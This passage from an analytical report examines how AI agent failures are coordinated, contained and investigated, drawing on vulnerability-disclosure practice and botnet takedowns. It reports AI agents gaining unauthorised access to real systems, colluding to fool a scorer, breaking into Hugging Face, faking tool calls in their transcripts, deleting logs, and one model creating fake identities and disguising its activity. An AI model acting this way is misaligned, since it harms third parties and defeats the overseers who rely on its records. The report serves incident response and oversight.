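This probably overstates Microsoft's skill, because the events aren't equally likely. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* cites a finding that only 5% of vulnerabilities are both present in organisations and known to have been exploited. If the other 95% count as fixed before any attack, the score for deploying a fix before attacks is 0.94, even if vendors were slow. CERT/CC suggests that comparing response teams with one another may be more useful than comparing them with chance. Microsoft's updates are also a fairly easy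 test of coordination, since most concern its own products.

When a case involves several vendors, each has its own V, F and D, while P, X and A are the same for everyone. For Heartbleed, Cloudflare's history began V-F-D-P and Yahoo's began P-V-F-D. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* therefore recommends aiming for a high median score with little variation between vendors. With five vendors, the median alone could be high even if one vendor's customers had no protection.

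If four vendors have fixes and the fifth doesn't, the coordinator must decide whether to publish. CERT/CC says coordinators usually publish once most vendors are ready, unless there is a reason to wait, such as when the slow vendor has most of the users or supplies hospitals. It acknowledges that there is no clear consensus on how to weigh these considerations.

### Vultron

Householder's Vultron is a proposed protocol for running such cases. Each participant keeps track of the report, the embargo and the six events, and tells the others when something changes. Much of this now happens by email, and a common protocol would let their software exchange the updates.

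Vultron's embargo rules deal with common disagreements. If a finder offers 90 days of secrecy and a vendor wants 30, a 30-day embargo takes effect and the two can negotiate an extension while it runs. A vendor that joins later should accept the existing embargo before it sees the report. If a vendor always publishes within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the others can wait two weeks before sending it the report. The participants can also end the embargo once enough vendors have fixes, even if some don't. When they can't agree, they can appoint a neutral coordinator to lead the case.

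Vultron's rules are not legally binding, so any participant can leave at any time, although a company that breaks one embargo may not hear about the next vulnerability. The rules also depend on participants being able to find one another, so Vultron would have helped the known vendors in AMNESIA:33 much more than the unknown ones.

### The six events in the hypothetical agent program

"Vendor aware" becomes at least four events, because the volunteers and the three developers may learn of the deletions at different times. Most of the 10,000 owners may never learn of them. In the model, an owner only installs the vendor's fix, but an agent's owner also controls its instructions and permissions. A careful owner could turn off deletion before any vendor had heard of the problem, which the model doesn't allow because V has to come before F.

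"Fix deployed" may never be complete. If a new version stops the deletions and 90% of owners install it, the other 1,000 owners still make 20,000 runs a day and cause a deletion about every two and a half days. If 99% install it, there is still a deletion about every 25 days. Reporting the percentage of owners who have installed the fix would therefore be more useful than a yes or no, but somebody would have to know how many owners there are.

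"Exploit public" may never happen, because the agent deletes files without an attacker. The nearest equivalent would be someone publishing a prompt that reliably triggers the failure.

Harm begins with the first unlucky run, before anyone responds, and the owners may not notice it for months. If harm counts as an attack, only the 13 histories that begin with an attack (A) fit the case. The best of them, A-V-F-D-P-X, has just 7 of the 12 desirable orderings. Even a perfect response would look mediocre on this scale, because the responders would lose five points for harm that began before they knew of the problem.

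CERT/CC's entry *vfdpxA* covers the state in which attacks have started but neither the vendor nor the public knows about the vulnerability, and it rates an embargo as not viable. Vultron likewise forbids a new embargo when there is evidence that adversaries are exploiting the vulnerability. An accidental deletion by an AI agent involves no adversary, so the rule doesn't literally apply, but the reason for it still holds, since secrecy can't prevent harm that is already happening.

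A fairer measure of a coordinating group's skill would be the number of harmful runs between the first credible report and the first warning to owners. At four deletions a day, a group that takes 30 days to agree on a warning allows about 120 deletions, and one that takes five days allows about 20.

### One model under many agents

If a single developer's model causes the deletions, the case resembles Heartbleed, in which many products contained the same flawed component. Unlike OpenSSL's developers, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every agent on the same day, without waiting for thousands of people to install a fix. But a change that reduces deletions could also disrupt agents that worked well, and their makers would have no time to test it. The developer could avoid some of this disruption by giving the main agent makers a few days to test the new version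 first.

Open-weight models are more like the libraries in AMNESIA:33. People download them, modify them and publish the results under new names. A developer can warn the public about the original model, but someone using a modified copy may not realise the warning applies to them.

Vendors also have to establish that one model is responsible. Suppose the three models each handle a third of the runs, and the first five reports all involve the same one. If the models were equally prone to the failure, the chance of this would be 1 in 81, since each of the other four reports has a one in three chance of matching the first. Five such reports are therefore fairly good evidence, provided that somebody collects them in one place and owners of each model are equally likely to report. If people report 1% of the deletions, collecting five reports takes about four months.

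Two sets of tests in 2026 provide a real example. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's tests. According to TechSpot, the same model was among those involved in break-ins during Anthropic's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, while in Anthropic's tests the access was a mistake. Similar behaviour in different settings suggests that the model contributed to both, though both organisations were testing it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

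### Similar failures in models from different developers

When models from several developers fail in the same way, the failures may have a common cause. The companies train their models separately, but they use similar training methods and similar hacking exercises. Each company has to find and fix the problem in its own model, which makes this closer to Spectre, a flaw in many manufacturers' processors, than to Heartbleed, a bug in one shared software library. Researchers also know of prompts that work on many developers' models, which Longpre and colleagues call universal flaws.

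The break-ins of 2026 offer an example of how developers handle such a problem. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* reports that this news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

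According to TechSpot, the search covered 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a practice system. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet by mistake.

The search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic had chosen runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it used an AI agent to look through them to save time. In August, while preparing records for METR, its staff found another set of runs with internet access, which contained the incident. Anthropic traced it to a January run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so it had been in the company's records for about seven months. A careful search can easily miss a serious incident if it covers the wrong set of runs, and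 Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake.

It is unclear whether a search like Anthropic's uncovered the Gemini break-ins that Fischer and Presta recount, or the escapes that Meta disclosed. Unless outsiders know how many runs each company searched, and how, they can't tell whether one company's models behaved better or the company looked less carefully.

No common body appears to have coordinated these searches. In a blog post, Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews, but each company could decide whether to do so. METR worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least one outside group could compare some of their records, but it wasn't METR's job to ask every developer to look for the same thing.

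The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the records but have no reason to look at them until someone outside gives it one, as a competitor's bad news did here. A coordinator could have sent every developer the same request in July, defining the behaviour, the period to search and what to report back. It could also have asked them to test their search methods on known incidents, since a method that finds 18 out of 20 known cases probably misses some unknown ones too.

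### Rivalry and competition law

A developer that searches thoroughly for failures and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that doesn't search at all. Competitors can use its report to win customers, and journalists can only write about failures they know of. A shared deadline for publishing results would reduce this problem, because no company would have to go first.

Competition law is another reason for caution. Rivals cannot legally agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and their lawyers often worry about any private meeting about products. Comparing traces of a failure is fairly safe. But if the three developers agreed to withdraw a feature or delay their next models, a regulator might treat this as an illegal agreement to limit competition, even if their motive was safety.

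Security companies share information despite similar worries. Antivirus companies have exchanged samples of malicious programs since the 1990s. In 2014 several competitors founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members must contribute attack data to remain members. That year the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break competition law. A 2015 American law, originally due to expire after ten years, added an explicit exemption for such sharing.

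But a trace of a failing agent exposes a fault in the developer's own product and may contain a customer's private files, whereas a malware sample reveals little about the company that shares it. The 2015 exemption was also for cybersecurity threats, which may not include an agent that deletes a folder by accident.

CERT/CC is a closer precedent, because vendors discuss faults in their own products with it. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) studied CERT/CC as a formal institution for cooperation between firms, using metadata from 434,000 emails sent through it since 1993. Rivals can evidently cooperate on embarrassing problems for decades when they work through a neutral body. AI companies have an early form of something similar, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.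 But it is less independent than CERT/CC, because the developers fund and run it.

For the hypothetical agent, a coordinator could ask all three developers to search for runs in which the agent program deleted a shared folder without being told to, and to report only how many they found and how many they searched. The coordinator wouldn't need to show any developer a rival's records. If one developer reported 60 in every million runs and the other two reported none, the coordinator would know whose traces to ask for.

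## Stopping agents when no owner can or will

Collecting and reading traces takes time, and the agents keep running meanwhile. If an ordinary coding error caused the deletions, the volunteers could end them with a patch, a tested change sent to every copy of the program to remove the fault. Owners forget to install patches, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists distribution, integration, cost and limited organisational capacity as reasons why people adopt existing fixes late or never. Even so, with a coding error the volunteers would at least have a fix to distribute.

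### Why behavioural failures rarely have a patch

Suppose the traces confirm that one developer's model deletes shared folders in 60 of every million runs and that the other two models never do. The developer cannot fix this by changing lines of code, as an engineer would fix a coding error, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes the methods behind today's agents as hard to observe and comprehend.

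The developer can train the model further on examples in which it leaves shared folders alone or asks first. But the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so this training may change other behaviour too. For example, the model might start asking permission to remove every temporary file, and annoyed owners might turn off the permission requests.

Such side effects can get past a developer's tests. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

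Owners may also stay on the old model. Developers often keep earlier versions available for months, because companies that build products on a model don't want its behaviour to change without warning. An agent that requests a particular version by name will keep getting it until the developer retires it.

Several faults may also combine to cause the deletions. Perhaps the program's standard instructions tell the agent to finish cleaning tasks without bothering the owner, the file tool treats a shared folder like a local one, and the model takes "free up some space" too literally. Changing any of the three might prevent the deletions, so each vendor can reasonably ask why it should be the one to make a change.

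An opinion piece, Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, argues that in the summer's escapes the models pursued the objectives they had been given, and that the environments meant to contain them were unreliable. This somewhat understates the models' role, since Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a British test that deliberately gave it internet access. But a model's environment is usually easier to change than the model itself. The volunteers could make their program move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them. This takes only ordinary code, which they can test in an afternoon and use with any model.

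However, an agent with command-line access can still delete files without using the program's own delete function. To prevent that, owners would have to limit the agent's permissions in the operating system, and many won't.

### Who can stop an agent

Until owners have made such changes, somebody may have to stop the agents. Five parties can do so. The table gives rough times, counted from when the party has the evidence and decides to act.

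| Who acts, and how | Evidence needed | Speed | Harmless use it interrupts | Agents it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer closes access to the model | The account or key behind the harmful runs | Minutes | Everything else the account does with the model | Agents on other developers' models or on privately run open-weight models |
| Host suspends the machine | A network address, the exact time and a credible complaint | Minutes, but often after days in an abuse mailbox | Every other program on the machine | Agents on home or office computers |
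| Credential issuer revokes the agent's keys or passwords | Which credential the agent used | Minutes, or up to hours if keys stay valid until they expire | Other programs that share the credential | Agents that need no credential or have another one |
| Tool provider or website blocks requests | Its own logs | Seconds to minutes | Other users at the same address or with the same software | Agents that go elsewhere or return under a new name |
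| Owner switches the agent off | Only a suspicion | Seconds | The agent's other tasks | Sub-agents or copies running elsewhere |

Noticing the problem usually takes much longer than stopping it. OpenAI apparently took 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

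Cutting off access to the model stops an agent at its next step, but not work already under way. If the agent has started a script that deletes old folders, the script will keep running. An agent cut off halfway through moving files may also leave some in the old place and some in the new one.

A website can block an agent quickly, but the agent can easily get around the block. In the British test, Mythos 5 created fake online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. Scientific American reports that when somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, but a website that only blocks usernames would have to block each new name the agent used.

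The right measure also depends on how the agent fails. An agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers needs to stop immediately, whatever else its owner uses it for. But in the case of the rare deletions, if the three models each handle a third of the program's 200,000 daily runs, the faulty one handles about 67,000 and causes all four deletions. That model's developer could prevent them by refusing every request from the program, but this would interrupt nearly 17,000 runs for each deletion prevented.

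Closing only the accounts of owners whose agents have just deleted a folder would achieve very little. At 20 runs a day, each of those agents would run for more than two years on average before deleting another, unless something in the owner's setup made another failure likely. A much better option is for the tool provider to refuse only calls that delete shared folders, which would leave most tasks unaffected.

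### The Conficker worm

The closest precedent for machines whose owners don't act is Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for the weakness the worm exploited, four weeks before the worm appeared. The security company Qualys estimated that about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Some owners rarely installed updates, and those with pirated copies of Windows were especially unlikely to.

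The best account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report commissioned by the US government. It draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm, who also reviewed the draft. This makes it partly a self-assessment, though several members insisted that it not gloss over the failures.

Every day, the infected computers all generated the same list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried to contact each one for orders from the worm's author. The author needed to register only one of these names, so defenders had to block all 250. Defenders couldn't use a domain to tell the worm to stop, because it accepted only code with the author's digital signature.

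At first a few researchers registered the domain names by hand. One company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day with its own money and asked for help with the fees (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). In early February 2009, researchers, Microsoft and the registries for .com and several other domain endings met in Atlanta. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, agreed to waive its fees, and the registries began blocking the names in bulk.

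The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help, many of which it had never dealt with. Most agreed. By 1 April the group had blocked all of the names, and nothing happened that day.

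The plan left hardly any room for error. In March the group missed two or three names, which helped the author move nearly a million computers to the new version. With the old version, a single missed name could let the author reach every infected computer online. Computers with the new version each tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would have let the author reach about 1% of them in a day. However, computers with the new version could also pass updates directly to one another, which no registry could prevent. A week after 1 April the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software.

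Some of the domain names the worm generated already belonged to real websites. Southwest Airlines owned one that the worm would contact on 13 March, and the airline redirected the address so that millions of infected computers wouldn't overload its servers. The group also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake, but restored them promptly after their owners complained.

Members regarded keeping the author away from the infected computers as their main success. It is hard to say how much damage this prevented, because the publicity may have frightened the author off, or the author may never have planned a large attack. Members were much harsher about the effort to clean the computers, which some called an "absolute failure". The patch and removal tools existed, but the group couldn't make anyone use them. Rodney Joffe, one of its leaders, complained that laws against running programs on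 other people's computers without permission stopped defenders from disabling the worm directly.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used records of Conficker-infected computers trying to reach the blocked domains, and found nearly a million still active after six years. After the peak, the number in the median country fell by about 37% a year, halving roughly every year and a half. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that its victims replaced their computers later than other people did.

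Several countries had set up national centres to warn infected owners through their internet providers and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on the rate of cleanup. The comparison included only a handful of countries with such centres, so it could have missed a small effect. Some providers may also have ignored a botnet that no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers did contact their customers, but some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

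This is discouraging for anyone hoping to warn the hypothetical agent's 10,000 owners. Conficker's victims at least had a reason to act, since the worm was on their computers without their consent, whereas the agent's owners installed it on purpose and it works well for nearly all of them. Asghari and colleagues recommend automatic updates, and the volunteers would probably achieve more that way than by sending notices.

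### Coreflood and the court order

In 2011 the US government went further against Coreflood, a program that intercepted private communications, including financial information, on hundreds of thousands of computers. On 12 April it seized five of the servers that controlled the infected computers, and a federal court in Connecticut allowed it to replace them with its own. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a replacement server, the server sent a command to stop Coreflood. According to eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data*, the government didn't need the computer owners' permission for this, and the FBI called the action the first of its kind in the country.

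The order had narrow limits. Coreflood started again whenever an owner restarted the computer, so the server had to repeat the command each time. The U.S. government told the court in *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that it would remove the program completely only for identified victims who consented in writing. Computers abroad received no command, and the FBI instead passed their addresses to foreign police.

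By 22 April the number of daily calls from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% elsewhere. The government said this was probably because Coreflood could no longer update itself, which let antivirus companies catch up with it, and because victims were receiving warnings. The large fall abroad suggests that the stop command only partly explains the drop.

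The number of calls is also an imperfect measure, because a computer calls more often if its owner restarts it and not at all while it is off. Many office computers were probably off on the last day measured, which was Good Friday. But the command clearly helped some victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing, because they were no longer leaking data. The court then extended the order, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011) notes that the order authorised the FBI and the US Marshals Service to run the substitute server.

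The Conficker group acted in more than 100 countries through voluntary cooperation, but it could only keep the program's author from reaching infected computers. The Coreflood team had a court's authority and could stop the program itself, but only in one country. Its method also depended on a technical weakness, because Coreflood accepted commands from the substitute servers, while Conficker would have rejected them. Both efforts worked by taking over something that every infected computer needed to contact.

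### What an agent can't run without

An agent on a hosted model needs the developer's service for every step it plans. The developer can therefore cut it off alone, which makes it easier to cut off than Conficker, which took the help of 100 registries.

However, some agent programs can switch automatically to a second model if the first stops answering, so closing one account could move the agent to another developer. People who fight botnets face a similar problem when malicious programs can receive orders in several ways. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the security company and its partners cut all four control channels of one botnet at the same moment on 26 May. The three developers in the hypothetical case would likewise have to close an owner's accounts together, which requires someone to tell them that the accounts belong to the same person.

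Cutting an agent off from its owner is less useful than cutting an infected computer off from whoever controls it. An infected computer is mostly idle without orders, but an agent already has its instructions and can keep following them for days.

If an agent uses an open-weight model running on its owner's computer, the model's developer can't stop it by closing a service. But many people run open-weight models on rented servers, because the larger ones need expensive hardware, and the company that rents out the server can suspend it. The hardest agents to stop are therefore those whose models run on private hardware, whether or not their owners can be found.

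Even there, most agents depend on outside services. An agent that sends email needs an account, and one that buys things needs a way to pay. Internet providers can also disconnect a customer, as some do when a computer is infected, though that cuts off everyone in the household. An agent that only deletes files on an office network needs none of these. If its owner doesn't act, the victims can only protect their own files.

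An agent that copies itself would be still harder to stop, because shutting down one machine would leave the others running. Matias and Zhang consider the University of Toronto's June 2026 demonstration of an AI-powered worm even more concerning than that summer's escape at OpenAI.

Sality shows how long a botnet without a central server can last. Its infected computers passed commands directly to one another. CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports that this design helped Sality evade disruption for an exceptionally long time, and that it infected more than 11 million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how CrowdStrike and police in four countries broke it up at the end of August 2026 by diverting the traffic between infected computers and seizing related domains.

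Even a botnet with no centre therefore depends on its computers being able to find and trust one another. Agents that cooperate over a network might have the same weakness. A single agent with its own model and instructions doesn't need other agents, so there may be no traffic to divert.

### Who may order a shutdown

A developer or host usually doesn't need a court order to stop a customer's agent, because its terms of service allow it to suspend accounts. Suspending an account is fast, but the company decides on its own and may not explain why. A court protects better against mistakes but takes longer. Piscitello points out that when a worm generates a new list of domains every day, waiting even one day for a court order can hold up the response.

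Some national registries nevertheless refused to block Conficker's domains without a court order, and a few said the request would violate their countries' rules. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The registry for China's .cn ending agreed quickly and, according to some analysts, took over domains that already belonged to other people, without checking who the owners were. Registries in different countries can therefore do too little or too much in response to the same request.

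Police usually deal with borders by acting in parallel, each under their own country's law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes how the United States, Canada and Germany did this against four botnets. But an order to a developer can have effects outside the country that issues it. If an American court told an American developer to close a Brazilian owner's account, the owner would lose the model without anyone touching a computer in Brazil. This would be convenient in an emergency, but the owner might have to hire an American lawyer to object.

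Mistakes would be common if developers closed accounts automatically. Suppose a monitoring program catches every harmful run and wrongly flags only one harmless run in 1,000. In the hypothetical case, it would flag the four deletions and about 200 harmless runs each day, so about 98% of the shutdowns would be mistakes. Developers should therefore respond to an automatic alarm only by pausing the task and asking the owner, unless the possible harm is serious enough to justify 50 mistaken shutdowns for each correct one.

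An American operation in April 2026 shows how to limit the damage from a mistake. Russian military hackers had changed the settings of privately owned internet routers to steal passwords. *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* reports that the FBI got court permission to send commands that restored safe settings and shut the hackers out. The FBI first tested the commands on the affected models, and it worked with internet providers to notify the owners. Any owner could undo the changes by resetting the router.

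Some operations have been less careful. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over domains belonging to No-IP, a company that gives home computers a fixed name on the internet, because criminals were using some of those names. Microsoft meant to let legitimate traffic through, but many of No-IP's customers lost their connections. No-IP said millions of innocent users were affected. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later settled with the company.

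A suspension can also be reversed, at least in principle. The owner should receive the reason, the time of the suspicious run and the address of a person who can lift the suspension. Emergency suspensions could also end automatically after a day or two unless someone reviewed and renewed them. Then an owner cut off by mistake would lose perhaps 40 runs, even if nobody read the complaint. Developers, hosts and agencies could agree on such rules before the next emergency. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

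### Blocklists and appeals

Websites could warn each other about misbehaving agents by sharing blocklists, as email providers have done since the 1990s. An email blocklist is a shared list of addresses that send spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's address and can reject the message if the address is listed. A blocklist for agents could identify them by their network addresses or by the keys they use to sign requests.

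A blocklist lets thousands of organisations act on one report, but it also spreads one mistake to all of them. A blocked home network address may pass to a different customer the next week, and that customer then can't send email because of something a stranger did. A key can cover many agents from one provider, so a website that blocks it because of one owner's agent also blocks all the others. Somebody could also falsely report a competitor's agent to get it blocked.

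Email blocklists need a way to appeal. RFC 6471, a 2012 guide to good practice, advises operators to publish their criteria, let entries expire, provide a way to request removal, and answer requests promptly. It also objects to charging for removal, since an operator could then earn money from its own mistakes. These rules would suit blocklists of AI agents well, but operators are not required to follow them.

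An owner who gets no answer can go to court, but the results are uncertain. Spamhaus, a blocklist operator then based in Britain, listed the American marketing company e360 as a spammer. e360 sued, and Spamhaus stopped defending the case because it didn't accept that an Illinois court had authority over it. In 2006 e360 won a judgment of $11.7 million. After five more years of proceedings, an appeals court reduced the award to three dollars.

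The owner may also have to appeal more than once. Asghari and colleagues cite a study of 85 blocklists which found that most entries appeared on only one list and that independent lists typically overlapped by less than 1%. A harmful agent could therefore be missing from most lists, and an owner listed by mistake would first have to find out which list a website used.

Appeals would also be harder to judge for agent blocklists than for email blocklists. A mail administrator can show that a server no longer sends spam, but an agent that misbehaves once in 50,000 runs will look harmless in almost any test. The blocklist operator would have to examine what the agent did in the run that led to the complaint, and an owner who hadn't kept the trace of that run would have no evidence to offer.

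## Preserving evidence and sharing what was learned

Both investigators and owners who want to contest a blocklist entry need a record of the run that went wrong. Engineers can often manage without such a record for ordinary software, because a coding error usually causes the same failure again when someone repeats the same steps. An agent's failure may be impossible to reproduce, so the trace of the first run may be the only evidence of it.

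### What investigators need and who has it

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for the action | Owner, and the developer if it hosts the model | The owner edits the instructions afterwards |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did | Owner and tool provider | Logging was off, or newer runs overwrote the log |
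| The model's written reasoning | What the agent was trying to achieve | Developer; owners often see only a summary | The developer deletes it on a schedule |
| Memory, and files the agent read | Whether something older influenced the agent | Owner | The agent rewrites its own memory |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether the agent was allowed to act | Owner, and whoever issued the credentials | The owner tightens the settings after the incident |
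| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and whether anyone can run it again | Developer, sometimes the owner | The developer retires the version |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent prompted the action | Whoever runs the system that carried them | Nobody knew the agents were using it |

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and drew up a list of 17 items. The list separates the tools an agent could use from those it used, and the autonomy it was designed to have from the autonomy it had during the incident. This distinction is useful because the hypothetical program might ask for approval before every deletion by default, while the owner whose agent wiped the accounting firm's folder had switched that off months earlier.

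The list also includes the chain of delegation, from the person or agent that first gave the task to the one that carried it out, and the identity behind each tool call. An agent may act through its user's account or its own, which affects what an unfamiliar login in the firm's records means. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. It may show only where on a web page an agent clicked, when investigators need to know that the button there was labelled "approve".

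The list has no separate entry for the model and its version, although developers need that information to find the cause of a failure. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open which items should be mandatory. That depends partly on what the evidence is for, since an engineer trying to reproduce a failure needs different evidence from a court deciding who is liable for it.

Nobody knows how long to keep all the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must cover tool calls or changes to memory. Six months can also be too short. Anthropic's staff found the company's fourth incident about seven months after it happened.

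### Leaks and attacks on the reports

Sharing a full trace is dangerous. The 17 items include authentication tokens, which an agent uses to log in, and anyone who steals a report containing a working token can log in too. Before sharing the trace, the owner should cancel the tokens and replace each with its own label, so that readers can still tell which calls used the same token. The trace may also contain the accounting firm's tax files and the owner's email.

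The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also expected people to attack the reporting system. Someone who knows what the reports record can design an attack that leaves no sign in them. An attacker could also cause an incident at a company that has to report it, in order to read the trade secrets in the report. If an agent writes or analyses the reports, instructions hidden in a trace could make it reveal or insert information.

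Publishing only combined figures doesn't fully protect the details of individual reports. If a reporting body publishes the average loss for every five incidents, a competitor that files four false reports can use the average to calculate the fifth loss.

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping much more information than anyone discloses. Public reports would use fixed categories instead of free text, with enough incidents in each category that nobody can identify a single company. "Agent deleted data in shared storage" would protect the accounting firm, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that the agent had taken "free up some space" too literally. Engineers and courts would therefore need fuller versions under stricter rules.

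### The intrusion at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to investigate agents from their traces. It examines OpenAI's incident of July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another, and they mostly discussed how to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

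OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, although the agents believed it did. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, so they didn't need the intrusion even to cheat.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in total.

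They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Allowing for overlap, they had about 1,300 in total. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, and a successor using the same name had organised hundreds of others. Until the last visit they had thought it was a stage of some joint project, so a report published after the first visit would have included that mistake.

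The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although most transcripts had small gaps. Other investigators could use this method when they have two records of the same events, such as an owner's trace and a tool provider's log.

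Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in all, and these contained faked tool calls, where the record showed one command but the agent had run another. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, so the investigators could tell that the agents wanted to trick the scorer and were not thinking about human readers.

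Some agents deleted logs on the machines they were working on, but this didn't affect the transcripts that OpenAI kept elsewhere. A private owner often has no second copy. OpenClaw stores an agent's memory on the owner's disk, where an agent with command-line access can change it. The makers of such programs could design them to copy each trace to a place where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

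The investigators had too much evidence to read in full. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only a million, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is over 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes in its analysis that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

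Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the inquiry as a failed test of the idea that people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI. Six days of work by three people, mostly with one company's models, is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. But future investigators should at least have a second developer's model check the first model's work.

### A good precedent on poor terms

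Wijk and colleagues think the inquiry set an excellent precedent for investigations by outsiders. OpenAI let them read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including raw reasoning that developers normally guard closely. They questioned nine of its researchers in some depth, and received more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment apart from free use of the models. They list the report's weaknesses at length, and state that the text discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to the conclusions.

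However, OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These terms left out agents' use of similar message boards before 26 June, their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. The investigators also could not test the deactivated model, which had run about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, which reduced the quoted passages of the agents' reasoning from over 100 in the private version to 30 in the public one.

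The investigators worried that a company might not invite outsiders again if this inquiry went badly for it. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Critics objected that other industries wouldn't call such an inquiry independent, since OpenAI controlled the access and could refuse it next time.

The critics are right about the terms, but their objections don't show that any particular finding is false. The most serious loss is probably the question about training, because other developers could have used the answer to check their own models. METR's request was broader. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated in depth, including the agents'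 motives.

### How aviation and computer security learn from incidents

Investigators in other fields also depend on people who have reasons to stay silent. Four American models deal with this in different ways.

| Model | How it gets information | Protection for those who report |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and other staff | NASA removes names, and the regulator waives penalties for many honest mistakes |
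| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Mandatory accident notices, wreckage, flight recorders and subpoenas | Courts can't use its findings on the cause as evidence in a damages suit |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 | Voluntary interviews and documents | No immunity, though the board could withhold sensitive details |
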